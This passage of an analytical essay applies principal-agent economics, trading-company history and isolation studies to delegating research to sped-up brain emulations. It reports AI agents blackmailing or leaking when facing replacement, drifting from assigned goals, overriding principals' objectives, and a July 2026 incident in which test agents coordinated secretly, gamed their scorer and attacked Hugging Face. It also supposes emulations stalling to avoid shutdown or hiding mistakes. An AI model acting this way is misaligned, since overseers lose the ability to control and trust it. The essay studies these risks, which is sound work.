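Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas challenged that view. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), they argued that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and limited it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. In *Managing the Manager* (1993), they built a mathematical model of the company's dealings with its managers and calibrated it with company records. Their estimates indicate that dishonest managers were a potential problem but that the company had them under control.

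That result depends on the model as well as the archive, because successful theft leaves little trace in the accounts. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, a thesis on the Hudson's Bay and East India companies, reaches the much less favourable verdict that distant employees had almost complete discretion over operations and served their own interests more often than their employers'.

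Hejeebu finds that the East India Company's salaries and bonds served little purpose, and that private trade combined with the threat of dismissal made its contracts work. The right to trade privately worked like an efficiency wage, except that the Company offered opportunities instead of higher pay. A dismissed man lost the ships, contacts and credit that made his own trade profitable, which hurt him far more than losing his salary. On this view, private trade gave the Company a hold over its employees even though it also tempted them to act against the Company's interests.

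Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman go further in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), arguing that private trade built much of the Company's network. They used logs, journals, ledgers and letters to trace 4,572 voyages by the Company's traders between 1601 and 1833, and mapped which ports the voyages connected each season. Captains who went from port to port for their own profit linked previously separate markets, creating a dense trading network that nobody in London had planned. Erikson and Bearman conclude that weak control over captains benefited the Company in the long run.

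Their method has an advantage over studies of accounts, because a captain could hide a private purchase much more easily than a detour to another port. But it can't show what the Company would have earned with obedient captains, who might have opened some of the same routes under orders. The Company also didn't always see private trade as a benefit. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were trading for themselves by 1620, and that those the Company caught faced dismissal and fines.

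These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An agent can disobey his instructions, enrich himself and still leave his employer better off than an honest but timid agent would. A principal who wants profit may accept this, but it is much less welcome to one who wants a particular question answered or a particular risk avoided.

The Dutch East India Company shows how a remedy can stop working. Hill, summarising a 1996 article by the sociologist Julia Adams, says that the company prospered for most of the seventeenth century by restricting its agents' shipping and trade, until English competition undermined its control. A rival gives an agent somewhere else to sell and another way to send money home, so the same restrictions bind him less. Hill also says the Dutch company was largely irrelevant by 1700, which is much too early, since it remained a major trading company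 well into the eighteenth century. His account of how competition weakened control doesn't depend on that date.

Hill's own research compares controlling colonial governors through high pay, which they would lose if dismissed, with controlling them through oversight by local settlers. He collected governors' salaries for 1864 to 1910. If London relied on high pay, it should have paid more where governors were likely to die sooner, because those governors had less future pay to lose. It should also have cut salaries once the telegraph let it dismiss governors faster. He argues that the telegraph makes a fair test because ships laid the cables in geographical order, so a colony's date of connection had little to do with its governor's behaviour.

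Neither prediction held. Salaries were lower in colonies where more settlers died. After a colony joined the telegraph network, its governor's salary fell by about £34 a year in 1910 money, with a standard error of £30. Average salaries ranged from about £1,900 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia, so any cut was small. But London may have left salaries alone out of habit, in which case the telegraph test is weak evidence of why it had set them so high.

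Hill concludes that the Colonial Office relied on local oversight. As colonies acquired large settler populations, it gave settlers control of domestic policy and left them to watch the governor, whose mistakes would affect them first. His evidence is mostly the order in which colonies gained self-government, and he does not test this claim as he tests pay. Local overseers help a principal only when they share her aims. The Cape gained self-government in 1872, yet Frere started his war a few years later. Self-government covered only domestic policy, and some of the people best placed to watch him hoped to gain land from the war.

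Together, the companies support the main objection to the analogy. Agents who all waited months for letters behaved differently depending on their pay, their prospects and what they could steal. But nearly every remedy that helped also relied on the agent wanting money or a career.

### What an emulation might want

An emulated researcher cannot sail home and enjoy an estate. Its family, if it still thinks of the original's family as its own, lives in a world where almost nothing happens during one of the emulation's subjective weeks. But an emulation is a copy of a person, and people who no longer need money usually still want other things.

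Computing time is the closest equivalent of private trade. If a delegate at *k* = 1,000 spends a tenth of its time on its own interests, it gets 800 hours for them, or twenty forty-hour weeks, while the principal sleeps for eight hours. The research would go a little slower, but she would have no reliable idea how fast it should have gone. Random checks of the log should eventually expose this, as long as she can tell a private interest from a promising digression.

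The chance to keep running is a more serious temptation, because a delegate can want it without any taste for luxury. If the principal plans to end the run once the problem is solved, the delegate has a reason not to solve it quickly. It could keep finding further questions, or leave notes that a successor would need years to understand.

Language models provide a little evidence that a system can act this way without being paid. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulated tests in which some models blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. This evidence applies only loosely to emulations, because language models differ from them in almost every respect and the experimenters built the conflict into the test. But a copied human brain would start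 with whatever fear of death the original had, without anyone having to build it in.

An emulation could also want more copies of itself, for company or as insurance against deletion, and it could get them by exaggerating how much help it needed. If it worked in a team, it might care about its standing there, which could lead it to hoard results or claim too much credit. It could also become more careful, because colleagues who think as fast as it does would notice shoddy work long before the principal did.

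For an emulation, legal freedom is perhaps the closest equivalent to going home with a fortune. It could not get this by stealing computing time, because only people outside could grant it. It would need allies or something to bargain with. A principal who controls the emulation's outside messages has a good chance of noticing if it seeks either. She should worry more if its work gives it an honest reason to talk to many people.

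A principal can remove some of these motives in advance. She could promise to keep the emulation running whatever it finds, so that it gains nothing by stalling. The promise would work only if the emulation believed it, and keeping it would take computing time. An emulation without legal standing would have to rely on her word, whereas a clerk could sue if he thought the Company had broken its covenant with him.

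### The levers a principal loses

Suppose instead that the emulation wants nothing for itself. It has no reason to steal, but the principal can't use rewards or penalties to keep it doing as she asks if its judgement or values begin to shift. She can still argue with it, alter it or stop it. The East India Company could often rely on a man who didn't care about its aims, as long as he cared about his own fortune and needed his post to make it.

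For an emulation that does want something, each of the old remedies has an equivalent, with new weaknesses.

| Company remedy | Equivalent for an emulation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Earned computing time that the principal holds back until she has checked the work | A new emulation has earned nothing, and may have nobody to stand surety |
| High pay | More running time than other employers offer | It may have no other employer to compare with |
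| Licensed private trade | A fixed share of its hours for its own projects | Its private thoughts and its work are hard to separate |
| Promotion | Longer runs, more copies, more authority | Each promotion also gives it more power to misuse |
| Dismissal | An end to the run | The threat gives it a strong reason to hide mistakes |

Speed causes another problem for any reward that waits for the principal's decision. A clerk served five years before he could become a factor, a period that a delegate at *k* = 1,000 would experience in about 44 hours of clock time. An annual bonus would arrive once every thousand subjective years. Even a reward at the end of the month would be 82 subjective years away, and an emulation that discounted the future at 5% per subjective year would value it at less than 2% of its face value. Nobody knows whether an emulation would discount in this way, but people tend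 to find distant rewards less motivating, and an emulation would presumably feel the time pass as they do.

Punishment has the same problem. Suppose the principal reviews the work once a week without pausing the run. A delegate that expects to run for fifteen subjective years would finish in under six days, so it would have nothing left to lose by the time she read about its offence. She could let a rule or a faster overseer award the bonuses and penalties, but then the delegate would be working to satisfy the rule or the overseer.

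Hejeebu's findings suggest that the principal could also create a private interest on purpose, by giving the emulation a tenth of its hours to spend as it liked and making clear that it would lose them if it cheated. That might keep a delegate of doubtful loyalty honest, but it would also give a loyal one a reason to count its hours and want more of them. The arrangement is therefore most useful when the principal has little trust in the emulation's values. If the principal already trusts them, it may introduce a conflict of interest that didn't exist before.

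### Does agency economics apply to AI at all?

The evidence from trading companies concerns human employees, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how far such evidence applies to artificial agents. The dispute began with a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while these measures become less and less meaningful. Some systems also seek influence for themselves, until people can no longer correct them.

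Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that this doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents. He argued that losses from imperfect delegation plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much to her agents. People would end up worse off in absolute terms only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as agents can be, yet the losses in these models are usually modest. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs help to run an estate or a kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers. He thought that anyone who believes AI is different has to show why.

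Hanson's case for modest losses is more reassuring about the share an agent diverts than about the total amount. If a delegate works at 1,000 times human speed and diverts 5% of its effort, the principal still gets 95% of a very large output, but the delegate does fifty people's worth of work for its own purposes. Hanson accepted that useful AIs might save their earnings and eventually own most capital, but he regarded this as a separate and already familiar concern.

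His own list of what makes delegation harder also gives some grounds for concern about sped-up minds. It includes impatience, actions that neither the principal nor other agents can see, and principals who can threaten extreme outcomes. A fast delegate may be impatient by the principal's clock, one that works alone has no colleagues to see what it does, and deletion is about as extreme an outcome as a principal could threaten.

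Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, took up the example of child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents under courts and institutions that punish the worst betrayals, so we can learn little from their results about agents too powerful to punish. A commenter replied that a list of deposed children does not by itself show that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous, since that would require evidence that advisers overthrow children more often than adults.

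Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents, and he did not think so. In his view, AI systems could collect ordinary rents for a long time and do the real damage later, using the influence they had accumulated. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can take, but not what the agent does with it afterwards.

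Their more general criticism is that economists have hardly studied cases in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search, and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers on the subject. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This assumption rules out nasty surprises, so these models can't be used to estimate how likely such surprises are. Results are also very sensitive to small changes in assumptions, so a finding about employees or used-car dealers may not carry over.

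Hanson replied that critics can say this about theory in any field. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that if this mattered as much as Carlier and Davidson thought, someone should be able to build it into a useful model. They answered that economists had told them such models teach little, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

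Their strongest criticism applies less to emulations than to AI systems in general. An emulated researcher starts with the intelligence of a particular human being, which is the kind of agent economists have in mind. It gains a large advantage by thinking for a thousand hours about a question to which its principal gives one, but any full-time specialist would have a smaller advantage of the same kind. The models' assumptions about pay and contracts fit emulations less well. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing wages with another resource that an AI wants, such as computing power, but this works only if the delegate wants it. They expect contracts with AI to be enforceable in practice, since people would stop using AIs that broke them. That protects the principal, but not an emulation whose principal breaks a promise.

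Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about the economics. They argue that systems of language-model agents already meet both conditions for failed delegation. Each agent sees information that its supervisor does not, and some models have pursued goals that nobody gave them. They divide AI deception into two kinds that economists recognise. A model that secretly works against its instructions is an example of hidden action, like an employee who shirks. A model that behaves well until people trust it with more power is an example of hidden type, like a seller who conceals a car's defects until the buyer has paid.

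They illustrate the remedy with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether her miner works hard. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. If she pays a fixed wage, the miner shirks and she can expect $1,000. If she pays him $100 for each $2,000 find, he works hard and she can expect about $1,433 after paying him.

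The example works because the miner wants the $100. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and they leave the design of suitable incentives to future research, naming reputation systems and tournaments among the candidates. They argue that because models are trained to maximise an objective, it is natural to treat them as agents who maximise their own gain. But a system trained with rewards need not want the reward itself, just as an adult who learned manners through praise need not want the praise.

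An early experiment suggests how an agent can come into conflict with its principal even when it has nothing to gain. S. Phelps and R. Ranson, who described their 2023 study in a comment under Hanson's post, gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both agents overrode their principal's objectives, and GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values it had acquired in training. A bonus would have done little to prevent that kind of disobedience.

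With an emulation, a principal could at least ask the original person before the scan what she would want as a sped-up mind and what she would be willing to lose. Her answers would initially be a reasonable basis for a contract, but they might describe the emulation poorly after it had lived ten years alone or among other emulations.

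## Absorption by a local society, and drift in isolation

An agent abroad could drift without stealing from his employers. If he lived among local people long enough, he might come to share their loyalties and judge his orders as they would. Local capture is this shift of loyalty to the society, allies or trading partners around him. Higher pay does little to prevent it, because a captured agent may sincerely believe he is doing right.

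### How a place wins an agent over

Absorption usually starts with practical needs. A clerk newly arrived in Calcutta did not know the fair price of rice or which merchants paid their debts. Local brokers gave him credit and told him about a war upriver long before London heard of it. Once he learned the language he could do without an interpreter, but by then he had friends who asked for favours, and in-laws too if he had started a family. In northern Canada, many fur traders married into the Indigenous families who supplied them. Such a marriage could bring a trading post more furs, along with relatives who expected help in a hard winter.

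After ten years, the clerk might have exchanged ten rounds of letters with the directors and eaten several thousand dinners with his neighbours. When his neighbours disapproved of something he had done, he heard about it the same evening, whereas the directors, whom he barely knew, complained about things he had done the year before. His neighbours' opinion would likely come to matter more to him. His employers could not simply forbid these ties, because a clerk needed local contacts to buy well.

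At its earliest trading posts, the East India Company tried to manage the social lives of its distant agents. It called these posts factories because its factors, or agents, lived there. The factory at Surat, the main port of the Mughal empire, was a single household. In March 1616 it had twelve English residents, and the one at Burhanpur had four. The directors asked about applicants' characters as well as their experience. In at least one voyage's orders, they told the chief factor to assemble his household for prayers every morning and evening. They hoped that men who ate, worked and prayed together would keep one another in order.

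In those years the directors seem to have worried more that their men would offend people in Surat than that they would grow too fond of the place. The English traded there with permission that Mughal officials could withdraw. Prince Khurram, officially the governor of Surat, complained to the English ambassador that the Company's people drank, quarrelled in the streets and drew swords in the custom house. The Company therefore had good reason to teach its agents to care what local people thought of them, which is also the first step towards local capture.

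The household noticed misconduct quickly but had trouble convincing the directors in London. In 1617 the Surat factors sent home William Lesk, a preacher whom the directors had chosen as a moral example. They also sent signed eyewitness statements accusing him of drunkenness, sexual misconduct and attempted murder. Lesk denied the charges in person. The witnesses were still in India, and many in the Company found it hard to believe such things of a minister. The directors had to decide whether to believe Lesk or a small community they could not observe.

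Modern companies have a milder version of the problem, since their managers abroad can telephone head office. In *Serving Two Masters* (1992), the management researchers J. Stewart Black and Hal Gregersen sorted expatriate managers by their allegiance to the parent company and to the local operation. Some had "gone native", and were strongly attached to the local operation but only weakly to the parent. Others were the reverse, some cared little about either, and some were loyal to both. Going native was more common among managers who had spent many years abroad and had weak links with head office. Dual loyalty was more common among those who had clear jobs and the freedom to decide how to do them.

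A manager can apparently grow attached to the people around him without caring less about the people who sent him. Black and Gregersen's evidence is only correlational, and a contented manager may be more likely to describe his job as clear. Still, the evidence suggests that an employer should worry at least as much about neglected ties to home as about new ties abroad.

### A mind without neighbours

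None of this can happen to an emulation that runs alone. It depends on its principal for electricity, computing power, reading material and news. If dependence produces loyalty, the emulation should be more loyal to her than any clerk was to the directors in London.

She can't provide much company, though, because even her daily letters would reach a fast delegate years apart. Other outsiders could hardly win it over in conversation, since a one-second pause before answering leaves a delegate at *k* = 1,000 waiting for 17 minutes. A letter might have more effect, because a mind that has had nothing new to read for months may reread a single page many times.

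An isolated emulation therefore escapes local capture, but it may still drift, because neighbours correct people as well as tempt them. They often tell someone that he has misremembered something, or that his new theory is silly. Alone, he might stay much as he was, or he might change because nobody corrects him.

### Crews behind a locked door

The closest human evidence comes from volunteers who spent months in mock spacecraft with a mission control that was slow to answer. The Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow ran the three longest studies discussed here.

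| | Mars-500, main mission | SIRIUS-19 | Mars-500, 105-day pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Six men | Three women, three men | Six men |
| Length | 520 days | 120 days | 105 days |
| Communication delay | Up to 20 minutes, for most of the mission | 5 minutes each way, except near the start and end | None for ten weeks, then 40 minutes for five |

In the main Mars-500 mission, from June 2010 to November 2011, the crew acted out a flight to Mars in 550 cubic metres of sealed modules, with a simulated landing about halfway through. According to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, the men could communicate with the outside only by email or video message.

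*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of a weekly questionnaire that asked each man whether he had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. Over 444 questionnaires, the men reported 8 conflicts with one another and 41 with mission control. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the landing but otherwise fell, from 23 in the first half of the mission to 12 in the second.

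*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern of "detachment" in Mars-500. As the simulation went on, the crew told mission control less about their needs and problems and made more decisions themselves, having found that they could do so without harming the mission plan. Mission control then knew less about life inside and found it harder to give practical advice. Both sides grew dissatisfied and began to act on assumptions about each other.

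The conflict counts depend on what the men chose to report. Two of them accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts. One of the two, who reported about half of them, had scored lowest before the mission on a test of how much people adjust their answers to look good. The other men may have had conflicts that they didn't report.

One man's sleep shows how a person in isolation can drift without a rival society pulling him away. His body clock ran on a day of almost exactly 25 hours, so he fell about an hour further behind the schedule each day and came back into step with it about every 25 days. The error was small and constant, and he lacked the daylight that normally corrects it. But four of his crewmates kept to a 24-hour day in the same modules.

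SIRIUS-19, in 2019, was a shorter simulated mission to the Moon. For roughly the first and last ten days, the crew could telephone mission control without any delay. They made 320 calls in the first ten days and only 34 in the last ten, but the average call lasted about two minutes in both periods. The crew also sent fewer video messages, down from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week near the end. They mentioned problems and requests less often too. Contact rose again only temporarily, around the simulated landing.

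The crew did not start talking again when the delay ended, which suggests that their habits had changed and that the delay alone had not kept them from talking. But people in an unfamiliar place have far more questions in their first ten days than in their last ten, and Supolkina and colleagues had no comparable crew with a live telephone line throughout. They think the crew probably became more skilled and needed less outside support, though they say mental fatigue is also possible.

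Whatever the cause, the crew members became more alike. In the first month, men and women communicated with mission control in noticeably different ways, but these differences later shrank. The crew members also came to describe one another as more similar to themselves. They grew more united about work but less united about whom they wanted to spend their free time with, especially after four of them left the other two for the landing.

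The psychiatrist Nick Kanas and his colleagues deliberately gave crews more independence. *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2010) describes the pilot. For the first ten weeks, mission control planned the work and talked with the crew in real time. For the last five, the crew planned their own work, with a 40-minute communication delay. The men reported better moods and more self-direction, their performance stayed about the same overall, and they met the mission's goals. The 18 people monitoring them from outside became more anxious and less sure what their job was.

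Those results may partly reflect the order of events. The independent period came last, when the men could look forward to getting out, and the delay started at the same time as the new way of planning, so the researchers could not separate their effects. In *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments*, Kanas, Saylor and colleagues (2010) report similar findings, including higher creativity, from three settings. But one of the three was a pilot for Mars-500, with the same mix of four Russians and two Europeans, so the two papers seem to overlap. In a later overview, *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions*, Kanas (2011) concluded that the evidence generally supported the safety of high autonomy, and he called for larger samples.

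None of these researchers reports a crew that abandoned its mission, but the crews did change whom they relied on. This is much less serious than conquering Zululand, but it could make a later change of aims harder to notice, because a principal learns much about her delegate from the questions it asks. A delegate that stops asking may have become competent, or may have decided that her answers aren't worth having.

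### From months to centuries

At *k* = 1,000, a delegate would live through the 520 days of Mars-500 in about twelve and a half hours of clock time. A subjective century, as long as seventy such missions, would take five weeks of clock time.

How far anyone can extrapolate depends on how a mind's aims change. Suppose they change by a small amount, called one unit, over 520 days. If the same push continues in one direction, the change grows in proportion to time. If the changes are random, many cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. If something keeps pulling the aims back toward where they started, the distance levels off.

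| How aims change | Distance after 520 days | Distance after a subjective century |
|---|---|---|
| A steady push in one direction | 1 | 70 |
| Random steps | 1 | About 8 |
| Random steps with a pull back towards the start, already levelled off | 1 | About 1 |

The same result after 17 months is thus compatible with very different results after a century. Nobody measured a unit of this kind in the crews. The researchers recorded moods, calls, conflicts and sleep, and someone can change greatly in any of these without wanting anything different from the mission.

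Members of a group also influence one another's aims. If each person's aims changed randomly and independently, and the group kept settling on the average, a group of 100 would drift a tenth as fast as one person alone. This is a reason to prefer a large team to a lone delegate, though copies of one person would probably change in similar ways, so their changes would cancel out less. The averaging also assumes that members moderate one another. In groups that reward whoever takes the most extreme position, members drift faster than they would alone.

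Members of a group can grow more alike while drifting together from their principal's aims, as the SIRIUS crew could have drifted from mission control's. If a principal asks ten emulated researchers whether they still share her aims and gets ten matching answers, she has learned that they agree with one another, but not whether they still share her aims.

The crews also had an easier time than a sped-up delegate would. The principal of a delegate at *k* = 1,000 would have to answer within 2.4 seconds to keep the delegate's wait to 40 subjective minutes. The volunteers knew when their isolation would end, and they had homes to return to, where people would ask what they had been doing. The men of Mars-500 had also trained together. In an earlier Moscow experiment, whose groups had not trained together, one participant left on day 63. Basner and colleagues note that this was probably because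 of a conflict at a New Year's celebration.

There are also very few crews. Mars-500 is closer to a single observation of how an isolated group behaves than to six independent ones, because the six men lived together. It tells us more about differences between individuals. More than half the variation in the men's weekly reports came from stable differences between them, and most of their reactions appeared fairly early and lasted. A principal therefore has some reason to watch how a candidate copes with a few months of isolation before scanning him, but much less reason to assume that someone who copes well for 17 months will want the same things after 100 years.

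### A society at its own speed

Two emulations running at the same speed can talk normally, however slow the rest of the world seems to them. If a principal runs a whole team at the same high speed, its members may therefore form the local society that a single emulation lacks.

The fullest account of such societies is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that emulations are cheap and uses standard economics and social science to work out how they would live. Hanson expects them to cluster at a few speeds, each about eight times the one below, because minds running at very different speeds would find it awkward to interact. Faster minds would have higher status, so the clusters would resemble social classes. In the most common kinds of job, whole teams would start together, retire together and socialise mostly among themselves. Newly copied teams would quickly develop distinct cultures.

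Hanson's last prediction matters most here. Two copies of one team would begin with the same members and memories, but after a while each would have its own jokes, grievances and ideas about good work. A principal who approved of the original team would need to look at each copy separately. The prediction is plausible because human teams grow apart in this way, although Hanson has no society of emulations to observe.

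Hanson's essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that shared norms and status markers are the parts of a culture that go astray. People can try a new song or tool individually and drop it if it disappoints them, but they can't easily do this with norms and status markers, which work only if most of the group accepts them. Bad norms therefore disappear mainly when cultures compete and the ones with better norms win. Hanson thinks present-day cultures drift because they change fast internally but have too little competition and variety.

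Hanson expects digital minds to change their norms as readily as people do, relative to their faster pace of life, but he also expects much stronger competition among them. Emulations would be so easy to copy that wages would fall to subsistence, and groups with unworkable norms would fail. A research team that a principal runs in isolation would face no such competition, because it has no rivals and the principal pays its costs. By Hanson's reasoning, its norms would drift without the selection that might correct them. But competition wouldn't ensure that the team worked on the principal's question either, because it favours norms that help a group survive, and a team can survive while ignoring that question.

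Hanson considers whether humans might prevent this by controlling digital minds so tightly that they could not form their own cultures. But he thinks such control could amount to slavery, might end in revolt, and would leave digital minds unable to help with humanity's own cultural drift. Even a principal untroubled by these objections would struggle to keep researchers from developing shared norms while asking them to criticise one another's work, since criticism depends on a shared sense of what counts as good work.

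Growing inflexibility may limit how long any one mind can drift. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. At *k* = 1,000, three subjective centuries take about 110 days. A rigid mind should drift less, but it would also be harder to talk out of the beliefs it had already formed. If younger emulations replace it, they may learn the team's norms from their elders, as new clerks did at Surat, so the culture could keep changing after its founders had retired.

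### The lone thinker

A principal could avoid creating a society by running one researcher alone. The essayist Gwern Branwen examines a close equivalent in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people go in, live there for a year, and come out after one day has passed outside. No people, objects or messages can get in or out in the meantime.

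In the essay, Gwern concludes that such a chamber would be much less useful than it sounds. Someone who forgot one document might have to wait a year for it. More importantly, research is a social process. Without explaining and defending their ideas to others, people easily pursue dead ends, make small but fatal mistakes, or reinvent something that another field already knows. A group in the chamber would do somewhat better, but it could still fall into groupthink or lack the right expertise. Gwern thinks academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would very probably waste their time.

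This kind of drift can happen without any change of loyalty. The researcher may care as much as ever about the principal's problem but spend forty years on a version of it that the principal would have rejected in a minute. Colleagues might have prevented this, but they would also have made it possible for a separate culture to form. Adding a second emulation does not help much if it shares the first one's blind spots.

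Gwern thinks emulations would be better off than people in the chamber. An emulation could use the internet, although at 365 times human speed, a page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes. It could switch to another task while it waited, or slow down to ordinary speed. These advantages depend on communication, so they help only as much as the principal lets the emulation communicate. If she seals it off completely to protect it from outside influence, it will be as isolated as the people in the chamber.

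A better arrangement might let the delegate read widely and send its drafts to outside critics, but restrict whom it can bargain with or ask for favours. The critics would be slow, so the delegate would do best to pause until each review arrived.

### What AI agents have done

Researchers can't yet test any of this on emulations, but they have tested whether language models keep to an assigned goal over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave AI agents the job of managing a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, while news articles and emails from unhappy clients and colleagues pushed it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. Nobody told it outright to change its goal. The experiment is closer to local capture than to isolation because the agent faced steady disapproval from the people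 it dealt with.

The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of money the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. All four models they tested drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. When the goal was to minimise emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably, and the best agent then kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel.

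Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a version of the experiment with newer models, released in 2025, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading, even under pressure. But when the same models took over from an older, weaker one that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently. In a related test, where the goal was due to change partway through, several models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

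Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did badly until the researchers specified that the goal applied to shares the fund already held, and then it did very well. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where an inherited record had a quite different effect, so the results may not generalise even among language models.

A new clerk at a corrupt trading post learned from its ledgers and his colleagues what people there considered normal. Similarly, a principal who replaced a drifted emulation with a fresh copy might pass on some of the drift by giving the copy all the old one's notes. The copy would know that someone else had written the notes and could doubt them, whereas the language models in the experiment received the weaker model's actions as if they were their own past.

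Arike and colleagues found that as the record grew longer, the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, and drift increased along with this tendency. Habit might have a loosely similar effect on a person, but people don't choose their next action by predicting how a long text would continue. The tests also covered simulated quarters of trading rather than years of experience, and the models' underlying parameters did not change as they worked, whereas those of an emulation that could learn would.

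A much larger incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can form a group even when their developer intends to keep them apart. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

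Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had not expected anything on this scale. She had thought a few agents might have escaped separately, or that one might have started several others. Instead, agents with no approved way to communicate had found one another and formed large teams to work on ambitious ways of cheating.

This may not have been drift. TechCentral.ie reports that several of the agents' joint projects aimed to trick the automated system that scored their test, and quotes a security expert who blamed the incident on roughly 200 impossible tasks. The agents may have been aiming for a high score from the beginning and found a forbidden way to pursue it. Drift in isolation would require their goals to change during the run, and the number who joined the attack can't establish that. It would be at least as interesting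 to know why about 500 of the agents on the board did not join.

The incident is also weak evidence about emulated humans. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and then from training that rewards success at tasks, whereas an emulation would start with one person's memories, attachments and conscience. Human researchers who discovered an unauthorised message board might report it, ignore it or use it to complain. The agents also had no years of shared life, so whatever united them was probably not a culture of the kind Hanson describes.

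The incident is more directly relevant to whether a principal can keep minds apart. OpenAI had not enabled communication between its agents, but they communicated anyway. Surat's factors could not avoid having neighbours, and a principal may be wrong to assume that an emulation on her own computers will have none unless she provides them.

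## Loyal agents who judge differently

Some distant agents disobeyed their orders because they thought the orders were wrong, not because they were stealing or had grown fond of the locals. If such cases make up much of the historical record, a sped-up mind with no use for money and no neighbours could still drift from its orders, and it might believe it was doing its job.

The unauthorised conquests that Anderson counted are a good place to look for loyal agents who judged differently. His telegraph figures suggest that slow mail made disobedience easier, but they don't explain why agents wanted territory that their governments didn't.

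### The view from the frontier

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson accepts that self-interest or a different attitude to risk could divide an agent from his government, but he thinks the most important cause was that they occupied different positions. Leaders in the capital were responsible for the whole empire, so they had to weigh events on one border against relations with other great powers and politics at home. A raid thousands of miles away seemed abstract to them. The agent was responsible for that border and little else. A threat that hardly mattered to the empire could be immediate and frightening to him, so he often wanted to act quickly and aggressively when his government preferred to wait. Anderson calls these outlooks the "view from the capital" and the "view from the frontier".

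Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, described the difference. In 1843 his general, Sir Charles Napier, conquered Sind, in what is now southern Pakistan, without authority from London. Ellenborough announced the annexation on 5 March, and The Spectator reported it in London on 13 May, nearly ten weeks later. Ellenborough defended the conquest in a letter to Queen Victoria. He wrote that a balance of power among several states kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had overthrown every such balance in India and had to remain supreme to survive. "The least appearance of weakness or of hesitation", he wrote, would unite everyone against them. He argued that India might therefore require measures that would be quite unsuitable in Europe.

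Ellenborough's argument implied that the Queen's ministers would have done the same in his place, and he did not claim that his aims differed from theirs. The argument depended on the factual claim that hesitation would bring a general uprising, which nobody in London could easily check.

Ellenborough was also defending the taking of Sind after the fact, and he had other reasons for it. According to the encyclopedia article *Ellenborough, Earl of*, he wanted to secure the north-western approaches to India and open a market for British goods along the Indus. He also knew that taking Sind would give the British control of a rival opium trade and add to India's revenues, and he gave Napier leeway to provoke Sind's rulers into rebellion. His motives were far from noble, but he was pursuing the interests of the part of the empire he governed, as someone judging from the frontier would, rather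 than stealing.

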